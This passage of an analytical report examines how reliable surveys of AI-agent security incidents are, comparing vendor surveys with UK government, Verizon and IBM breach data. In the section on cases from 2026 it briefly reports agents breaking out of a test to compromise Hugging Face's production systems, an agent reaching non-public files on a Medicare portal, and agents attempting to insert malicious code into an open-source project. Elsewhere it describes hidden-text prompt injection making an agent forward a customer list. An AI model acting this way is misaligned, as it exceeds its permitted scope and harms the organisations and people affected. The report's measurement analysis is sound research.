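A reported rate of 47% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 74%. Assuming that organisations miss many incidents is not enough to tell whether 47% is too low, because some may also report incidents by mistake. If 60% of organisations that had an incident report one, the true rate is above 47% if 10% of those that had none also report one, but below 47% if 40% do.

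The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If sensitivity is 60% and the false-positive rate is 40%, that difference is 0.2, so a margin of ±5 points in the reported rate becomes ±25 points in the estimated true rate. If the two are equal, the formula has no solution, because the reported rate would be the same however many organisations had an incident.

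The reported rate always lies between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity. AvePoint's 88.4% therefore means that either at least 88.4% of organisations with an incident recognised it, or at least 88.4% of those without one reported one by mistake. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that companies know little about what their agents do.

The explanation may be that some organisations have many incidents and need to recognise only one of them to answer yes. If a firm has a 30% chance of recognising each incident, independently of the others, and has six in a year, the chance that it recognises at least one is

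1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%

A company can therefore miss most of its incidents and still answer the survey correctly.

Error rates may also differ between groups of respondents. Executives might hear only about serious incidents, while engineers might hear about more incidents but also more false alarms. If the true rate is 40%, executives with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5% would report a rate of 23%. Engineers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 25% would report 47%. This could help explain why NeuralTrust's security leaders reported fewer incidents than the IT and security professionals in CSA's surveys. It does not fit Trellix's survey, in which 95% of security chiefs reported a linked incident.

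Doctors measure a test's sensitivity by trying it on people whose illness they have confirmed another way. A survey firm could similarly compare a sample of answers with the respondents' logs, but this would work badly where the logs do not name the agent. It could instead ask some companies for permission to plant a harmless instruction in an email to one of their agents. The share of security teams that noticed the result and identified the agent would give a rough estimate of sensitivity for that kind of incident. The false-positive rate would need a separate test, perhaps with faults staged in ordinary software.

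### How the number of agents raises the rate

As with Trellix's insider incidents, one incident in the year is enough for a company to answer yes, so a yes becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. If each of *n* agents has a yearly chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Agents | 1% yearly chance per agent | 0.5% yearly chance per agent |
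|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% |

If each agent had a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, 87% of companies with 200 agents would report one, although 99% of agents would have caused none. The share of companies reporting an incident can therefore be close to 90% even when the rate per agent is low.

Organisations in Gravitee's survey had an average of 36.9 agents each, according to CSO Online. If every organisation had that many, the 88% with an experienced or suspected incident would imply a yearly chance of about 5.6% per agent. The chance would have to be higher if some organisations had more agents than others, as they surely do, because a company with hundreds of agents raises the average a great deal but can add only one "yes" to the survey.

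Growth in the number of agents makes comparisons between years misleading. If a typical company goes from 50 agents to 200 while better security halves each agent's yearly chance of an incident from 1% to 0.5%, the share of companies with an incident still rises from 39% to 63%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each agent has a 1% chance per year of being wrongly blamed for an incident, 87% of companies with 200 agents will have at least one false alarm in a year. The false-positive rate in Rogan and Gladen's formula would then be much higher for companies with many agents than for those with few.

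Agents often share an AI model, a credential or a faulty setting, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose a company has 200 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is 87% if the agents fail independently, but 18% if they fail together in groups of ten. A survey that counts affected companies would make the grouped agents look much safer, although the same number of agents would fail on average.

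Incidents per thousand agents would be a better measure of how risky agents are, but a company can calculate it only if it knows how many agents it has. If it knows of only half its agents but records incidents involving any of them, the rate will be twice as high as it should be. Gravitee's estimate of more than three million agents in the US and UK also depends on respondents knowing how many agents they have, because it multiplies the average number they reported by the number of large firms.

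### Reasons to hide incidents and reasons to report them

Some people know about an incident and keep quiet. An employee whose unapproved agent leaked a file cannot report the leak without admitting to using the agent. Okta found that only 6% of workers who used unapproved AI tools said one reason was that they did not know they needed approval. The others may have had good reason to keep quiet, since Okta also found that the most common response to unapproved AI was to block access to it. Okta sells an alternative to blocking, but its warning that blocking drives such use "further underground" is reasonable.

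Security chiefs have reasons to hide incidents. An admission could reach customers, regulators or insurers, and an incident may reflect badly on the person whose job was to prevent it.

On the other hand, incidents can help a security team get funding. In Okta's survey of security chiefs, 39% said limited budget or headcount was a barrier to securing AI, and only 31% felt fully aligned with their executives and board on acceptable AI risk. Okta advises security chiefs to bring "data-backed risk benchmarks" to meetings with leadership. Token Security writes that its survey's figures on the effects of incidents "belong in a board presentation". Dashlane's *Rethinking Authentication Risk* recommends uncovering unapproved AI partly to "build the case for resources and investment".

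Budget requests are more likely to affect what a company records as an incident than how it answers a survey. A respondent has little reason to invent an incident to support a request, since one answer barely changes the survey's result and the respondent's own board never sees that answer. But if the office-equipment firm's security team wants a new monitoring tool, it may record a doubtful export as an agent incident. A colleague who consults that record months later can answer the survey honestly and still repeat the mistake.

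Anonymity makes it safer to admit an incident, but also safer to invent an answer, since nobody can check it. Okta describes its survey of executives and workers as "double-blinded", which in market research usually means that the respondents do not know who the sponsor is and the sponsor does not know who they are. The research firm that recruits people by job and employer may still know who they are. In the survey, 16% of workers admitted sharing login credentials or passwords with an AI tool.

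Survey researchers have a method that protects respondents even from the people running the survey. In one version of randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each respondent privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. No single "yes" then reveals an incident. If everyone follows the instructions and knows the true answer, sensitivity is 100% and the false-positive rate is 50%, so Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the true rate. A survey in which 60% answered "yes" would imply

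(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 20%

The method does not correct for incidents that respondents never found out about, and it makes the estimate less precise. With a random sample of 418 and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about ±9 points, compared with ±4 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

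## What evidence from outside the surveys shows

The surveys on agents all rely on people who chose to answer and who often could not see what their agents had done. Official statistics, breach investigations, automatic records and public cases have different weaknesses, so if they matched the survey findings, that would support those findings more strongly than a match between two competing vendors' surveys.

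### A random sample of UK businesses

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office pay for a yearly survey of cyber attacks on organisations. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos chose the businesses at random and spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security at each. It then weighted the answers to match the UK's mix of sizes, sectors and regions.

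DSIT's survey used a random sample, so its margin of error is valid, at ±2.6 percentage points for a result near 50%. The simple formula gives ±2.1 points for 2,112 businesses, but weighting makes their answers only as informative as about 1,376 unweighted ones.

In the survey, 43% of businesses and 69% of large businesses (those with 250 or more employees) had experienced a breach or attack in the past twelve months. The definition is very broad and includes accidental breaches and attacks that the defences stopped. Of the affected businesses, 51% had experienced only phishing.

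Gravitee's survey of December 2025 covered 750 executives, a third of them in the UK and all at firms with more than 250 employees. In that survey, 88% of firms reported an actual or suspected agent-related incident. By comparison, 69% of large businesses told Ipsos they had experienced a breach or attack of any kind, including phishing emails. Agent-related security incidents are one kind of breach, so they should not be more common than all kinds together.

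Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the Ipsos and Gravitee figures. Ipsos questioned only 155 large businesses, but even with a margin of error of about 7 points, the top of its range is well below Gravitee's 88%. Gravitee's respondents could include suspicions and privacy problems that nobody would report to Ipsos as a breach, and two-thirds of the respondents worked in the US. Underreporting to Ipsos may also account for some of the difference. DSIT points out that businesses can report only what they have detected, that they may want to look good, and that those with the worst incidents may decline to take part. Even so, it is hard to believe that 88% of large firms had a security incident involving an agent, in the ordinary sense of those words.

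From 2012 to 2015, the UK government published surveys that used a self-selecting online sample weighted towards large businesses. Most surveys on AI agents use a similar method. DSIT considers the 2012 to 2015 results impossible to compare with the government's current series, which uses a different method.

### How many businesses use AI at all

A company that doesn't use agents can have an agent incident only through someone else's agent. The UK survey first included questions about AI in 2025, but they covered AI tools in general rather than agents.

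| Businesses | Had any breach or attack | Had adopted some AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (50 to 249 employees) | 65% | 39% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 45% |
| All sizes | 43% | 21% |

Another 45% of all businesses considered AI irrelevant to them. Since AI tools include chatbots and writing aids, the share with agents must have been lower than 21%. The ServiceNow poll, in which 88% of "UK firms" had an agent-related incident, therefore cannot describe UK firms in general. For that to be possible, adoption would have had to quadruple within months, and nearly every adopter would have had to experience an incident.

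According to DSIT, micro and small businesses make up 97% of UK businesses with employees, so a survey of large companies leaves out nearly all of them, even if it reports its results as percentages "of organisations". ServiceNow and the other vendors presumably never meant to describe small shops and workshops.

The 21% may be too low, because managers do not always know which tools their staff use and could sincerely tell Ipsos that the business had adopted no AI when many employees were using it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on security software that watches for data leaving company devices, counts 45% of employees as regular users of AI on those devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It also reports that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to the company.

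The UK survey has no category for incidents involving agents. If the sales agent at the office-equipment firm opened files it should not have, the firm might report unauthorised access by staff. A theft using the agent's key would count as unauthorised access by outsiders, and the firm could put anything else under "other". Among large businesses, 6% reported unauthorised access by staff, 3% unauthorised access by outsiders and 7% "other" breaches, so at most 16% reported any of them.

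This total allows a rough check of the vendors' rates. If 18% of the large businesses with AI tools had a confirmed agent incident, as in VentureBeat's survey, that would be 8% of all large businesses (0.18 × 45%), which is within the 16%. A rate of 88% would give 40%, which exceeds it. The check is rough because a respondent might have classed a hidden instruction in an email as phishing, or not thought of an agent's mistake as a cyber breach.

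*UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that some security specialists questioned whether the government's approach matched the scale of AI-driven threats. The overall breach rate was 43%, the same as the year before, but it could have stayed the same even if agents had caused incidents. A business that receives phishing emails every year is already counted in that rate, so an agent incident would not change it.

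Ipsos could resolve much of the uncertainty by adding one question, asking businesses with AI tools whether an agent had been involved in a breach. The effective sample size would be about 290, enough for a margin of error of about ±6 points, which no vendor's survey can provide, whatever its size.

### Breaches that somebody investigated

Verizon, the US telecoms company, collects records of security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Its 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity asked about nearly the same twelve months, and 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent.

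The entry requirements are much stricter than a survey's. An event must have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The record must also contain at least seven details, such as the kind of attacker, unless the event was a confirmed breach or a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. An incident counts as a breach only if it led to the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". Many events that survey respondents reported as data exposure would probably fail this test.

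Verizon classifies the parties responsible as external, internal or partner. External actors were involved in 88% of breaches and internal ones in 12%. The definition of external includes acts of God and random chance, and the definition of internal includes interns, but neither mentions AI agents. The table shows how investigators would probably record four events at the office-equipment firm.

| Event | Probable record |
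|---|---|
| Agent emails one customer's terms to another | Breach, internal actor, error (misdelivery) |
| Agent deletes customers on a mistaken instruction | Incident, internal actor, error |
| Criminal uses the agent's stolen key | Breach, external actor, stolen credentials |
| Hidden text makes the agent forward the customer list | Breach, external actor |

The agent does not appear in any of the four records. This has already happened with a real case, the Salesloft Drift breach, in which attackers used access that customers had granted to an AI chat tool. Verizon describes the tool as a Salesforce plugin and discusses the campaign as an example of breaches through third parties, which were involved in 48% of all breaches. Both descriptions are correct, but nobody searching the data for AI would find the breach.

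Adding a field for agents would not be enough, because Verizon leaves a record out of the calculation for any detail that is unknown. About 2,700 of the breaches had an internal actor, but the breakdown into ordinary users, administrators and other types covers only 1,000. If investigators often cannot tell an agent from the employee whose login it uses, a percentage for agents would come from the minority of cases with good logs.

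The Verizon data also cannot give an incident rate, because they contain no organisations without incidents. They are not a random sample of breaches either. The contributors change over time, and Verizon does not claim that the findings represent all breaches. The data's strength is that an outsider has usually checked that the incident happened, which is not true of any survey on agents.

Most of the AI material in the 2026 edition concerns attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied data on 793 people or groups it had caught misusing them. The median person or group had sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observed uses involved rare techniques. The edition mentions companies' own agents mainly in forecasts. Verizon recommends special attention to service and machine accounts because these will likely be the ones exploited in "our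 potential agentic AI future".

That wording suggests that agents were not yet prominent in the breaches its contributors had investigated up to October 2025. This evidence is weak because the contributors had no standard way to record whether an agent was involved. But somebody would probably have noticed if agents had caused a large share of 22,000 breaches.

Official summaries can distort these data as easily as they can distort survey results. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that employees' use of *unapproved* AI tripled to 45%. In the full report, the 45% are employees who regularly use AI, "authorized or not".

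### IBM's three figures about AI

The other well-known study of breaches, IBM's latest *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. IBM sells security products, so the arrangement resembles that of the agent surveys. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the evidence comes from interviews, so it is also partly of the same kind. Its advantage over the agent surveys is that each interview concerns a particular breach that the organisation has had to deal with.

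News stories have quoted three figures about AI from the 2026 edition, and people could easily mistake any of them for a rate of agent incidents.

| Figure | Share of what | What AI had to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | Breached organisations | Someone attacked the organisation's AI models or applications |
| One in four | Malicious breaches | The attackers used AI, mostly for impersonation and malware |
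| 43% | Security incidents | Staff had used AI tools without approval |

The first comes closest to agents. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications. That would include hidden instructions that redirect the sales agent, but not the agent emailing the wrong customer without being attacked. The definition also covers attacks on chatbots and on models that take no actions, so the share involving agents is smaller by an unknown amount.

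IBM's 20% is a share of organisations that had all suffered a breach, so its similarity to VentureBeat's 18% and NeuralTrust's one in five is a coincidence. If 10% of all organisations have a breach of this kind in a year, IBM's 20% would be 2% of all organisations.

The figure on unapproved AI tools, or "shadow AI", has grown fastest. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the share of security incidents involving these tools more than doubled in a year to 43%. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* gives the 2025 edition's figure as 20%, but of organisations rather than incidents. In either case, the typical event is probably an employee leaking company data by pasting it into a chatbot, whereas an agent incident usually means that the AI did something.

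IBM's study does add something on access. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, while 40% of all the organisations had such controls. Taking the AI-related breaches as 20% of the 602, about 111 of the 361 organisations without controls had one, compared with about 10 of the 241 with controls:

111/361 = 31%, and 10/241 = 4%

That ratio is even larger than the one Teleport found between organisations with broad and narrow AI permissions. The same doubt about hindsight applies, and the definition of a control may also have differed between the two questions. IBM found that the causes were often familiar faults in the surrounding systems, such as a compromised API or a badly configured cloud service, rather than faults in the model.

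### What automatic records can show

Telemetry does not depend on anyone's memory, but software must interpret each record. The clearest example is Arkose Labs' data on AI agents' visits to websites in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by Stojan. Arkose Labs classified 77.4% of the agents' sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. In 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions, the website received no verified information about which agent was visiting or on whose behalf.

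Bot-detection products generally use technical details of the browser, the network address, and the timing of clicks and typing to estimate whether a visitor is a person, an ordinary bot or an AI agent, and whether its purpose is harmful. Nobody knows the right answer for most sessions, so it is hard to check how often the software is wrong. Arkose Labs sells such software and benefits if websites decide they need help recognising agents.

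The method could make the 97.7% figure too low or too high. It counts an agent that behaves exactly like a person as a person, and leaving out such agents, which presumably disclose nothing, lowers the figure. Customers whom the software mistakes for agents also carry no disclosure, so including them raises it.

The second error can be large because people greatly outnumber agents on most websites. Suppose a shop's website has a million visits by people and 10,000 by agents, and that agents identify themselves in 1,000 of their visits. The true share without disclosure is 90%. If the software recognises every agent but also mistakes 1% of the people for agents, it will count 20,000 agent visits, 19,000 of them (95%) without disclosure.

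Still, no plausible error would bring the 97.7% figure below half. Few agents could be expected to use methods of proving their identity, such as the signatures proposed under Web Bot Auth, because these methods are new. The finding is good evidence that websites seldom get a verified identity from the agents that visit them. It does not show whether a company can tell its own agents' actions from those of its staff, which the Cloud Security Alliance asked about. A missing disclosure is also not an incident, and Arkose Labs itself classified most of these visits as harmless.

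Other telemetry counts attempted attacks. According to Stojan, the security firm Check Point found that detections of longer malicious prompt injections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. If each prompt had a 1% chance of containing one, independently of the rest, a company would need only 300 prompts for a 95% chance of receiving at least one:

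1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Real attacks come in clusters, so many companies would go a long time without one. But if security managers count every malicious prompt that a filter blocks as a near-miss, almost any company that uses agents heavily will have had one.

Traffic figures are harder to connect with incidents. Verizon reports that traffic from AI bots was growing by 21% a month. At that rate, it would be almost ten times as large after a year. Much of this traffic could come from software that collects web pages for AI companies, and more visits do not necessarily mean more harm.

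### Three cases from 2026

In some public incidents, there is little doubt that an AI agent was involved. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two of these alongside the results of Trellix's survey. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, though apparently no personal medical information. In July, agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

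*Cyber roundup* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, mentions a third incident. During testing by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took part in harmful activity, including attempts to put malicious code into an open software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

Whether a survey would count these cases depends on who answers and which agents the question covers. Hugging Face and the office that runs the Medicare portal both had a security incident linked to an agent, but both could truthfully answer no if asked only about agents they had deployed themselves. Arkose Labs' question would include these cases because it covered agents that outsiders use against a company.

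The organisations that ran the agents would answer differently. For them, each case was a scope violation, because an agent set to research medicine spending is not meant to read private files. A question about agents exceeding their intended scope would therefore count the operator but not the victim. A question about any incident "linked to" an agent would count both, so one event would add two organisations to the survey's total.

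The investigation reports would also treat the cases differently. The Medicare case would meet Verizon's definition of a breach if investigators confirmed that the agent had obtained the private files, but Verizon would class the actor as external, like any other intruder. IBM would not count the case as an AI-related breach, because the agent attacked a statistics portal and not an AI system. The Hugging Face case might count as one if the agents reached the models or applications the company hosts.

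Two of the three cases began in tests, which probably explains why the agents' role is so clear. People who test an agent normally know which agent is running and record what it does. The UK institute could also replay the scenario to see whether the model would attack again. A company that finds a strange entry under an employee's login has none of these advantages. For the Medicare portal, the visitor's own log would be the best evidence, since a website's records often cannot show that a visitor was an agent.

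Public cases over-represent tests, public bodies, well-known companies and agents that did something unusual. An ordinary sales agent that sends a contract to the wrong customer will not make the news. A list of public cases can show that a kind of incident happens, but not how often.

### Incident databases and reporting duties

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, which could in principle provide a count independent of the surveys. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.

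One of its entries, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents*, summarises a 2026 report in which 32% of organisations had experienced breaches related to APIs. According to an AI-generated note, the monitor lists the entry as a hazard because the article describes no specific incident. This label is right, but the entry's title refers to a surge in incidents. A researcher who searched the monitor for agents and counted the results would count a percentage from a report as a case, and might then cite the total as independent support for the surveys.

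The 32% refers to breaches that involved APIs, not to incidents that agents caused. The link to agents is that they also rely on APIs, which ordinary programs have used for decades.

Legal duties to report breaches produce more reliable records, since a company can face penalties for staying silent. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation must tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither rule specifically requires them to say whether an AI agent was involved. A company could comply fully by reporting that an email went to the wrong person, without mentioning that an agent sent it.

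These duties also affect which breaches appear in the investigation data. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) warns that differences between industries can come from reporting requirements. Of the 1,492 healthcare incidents in the data, 96% were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% of the 3,809 in finance and insurance. This is probably because laws on patient data bring confirmed breaches to light, while much of what investigators receive from banks is other kinds of incident. Hospitals are unlikely to be that much worse at stopping an incident before data leaks. If regulators began asking about agents, recorded agent incidents could also jump without any change in what agents do.

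Most incidents are never reported to a regulator. In the UK survey, 62% of businesses that had a breach or attack kept an internal record of it, and only 40% reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation.

### Few public cases and many reported incidents

The small number of public cases may seem to refute the high survey rates, but both can be accurate. Suppose that 10,000 companies use agents and that 47% of them have an incident in a year, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity. In the UK survey, 19% of affected businesses suffered any negative outcome. Applying that share, and then the 40% that report outside the organisation, leaves

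10,000 × 0.47 × 0.19 × 0.40 = 357 companies

If one in ten of these reports becomes public, and a third of the public accounts identify the agent, about twelve cases would be known from 4,700 affected companies. These two shares are invented, and serious breaches are more likely to be reported than minor ones, so the number of known cases could be several times higher. It would still be far smaller than the number of companies that could answer yes to a survey.

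Public cases cannot confirm the survey rate, because a lower rate could produce the same number of them. With VentureBeat's 18% instead of 47%, the same calculation gives about fourteen public cases before the final step, and about twelve after it if the accounts nearly always identified the agent.

A single event can also affect many companies. The Salesloft Drift attackers took data from hundreds of Salesforce customers, each of which could have reported an incident linked to an AI tool. An incident database would probably have one entry for the whole campaign.

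The scarcity of public cases is more informative about severity. If CSA's survey for Token Security is typical, about 40% of companies had data exposed through agent-related incidents within a year. If most of those exposures had sent customers' personal data to strangers, thousands of companies would have had to notify regulators, and often the customers too. Some would have done so without mentioning an agent, but probably not nearly all of them. Many of the exposures were therefore probably small or stayed inside the company, as when an agent read a file it did not need.

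The official figures on cost support the same conclusion. Businesses in the UK survey put the median cost of their most disruptive breach at £0. For medium and large businesses it was £30, and the costliest 5% of cases cost £10,000 or more. About four in five affected businesses in the same survey had no negative outcome, which makes it harder to believe that every organisation in the Token Security survey that had an incident suffered material impact. The UK figures cover cyber breaches in general, including phishing emails that nobody opened, which lower the costs. Agent incidents could be worse on average.

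IBM gives an average cost of $4.99 million per breach. This is compatible with a median of £0, partly because IBM studied only organisations that had data breaches. IBM's average for prompt injection attacks is higher, at $5.89 million. However, only about 120 of the 602 organisations had any AI-related breach, and only a fraction of those had prompt injection attacks, so one or two huge losses could account for the difference.

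Insurers will mainly see costly incidents, because businesses can't claim for a breach that cost them nothing. In the UK survey, 47% of businesses had some cover against cyber risks, but only 10% had a policy specifically for them. Claims data on agents would therefore be better evidence of what the worst incidents cost than of how many companies have incidents.
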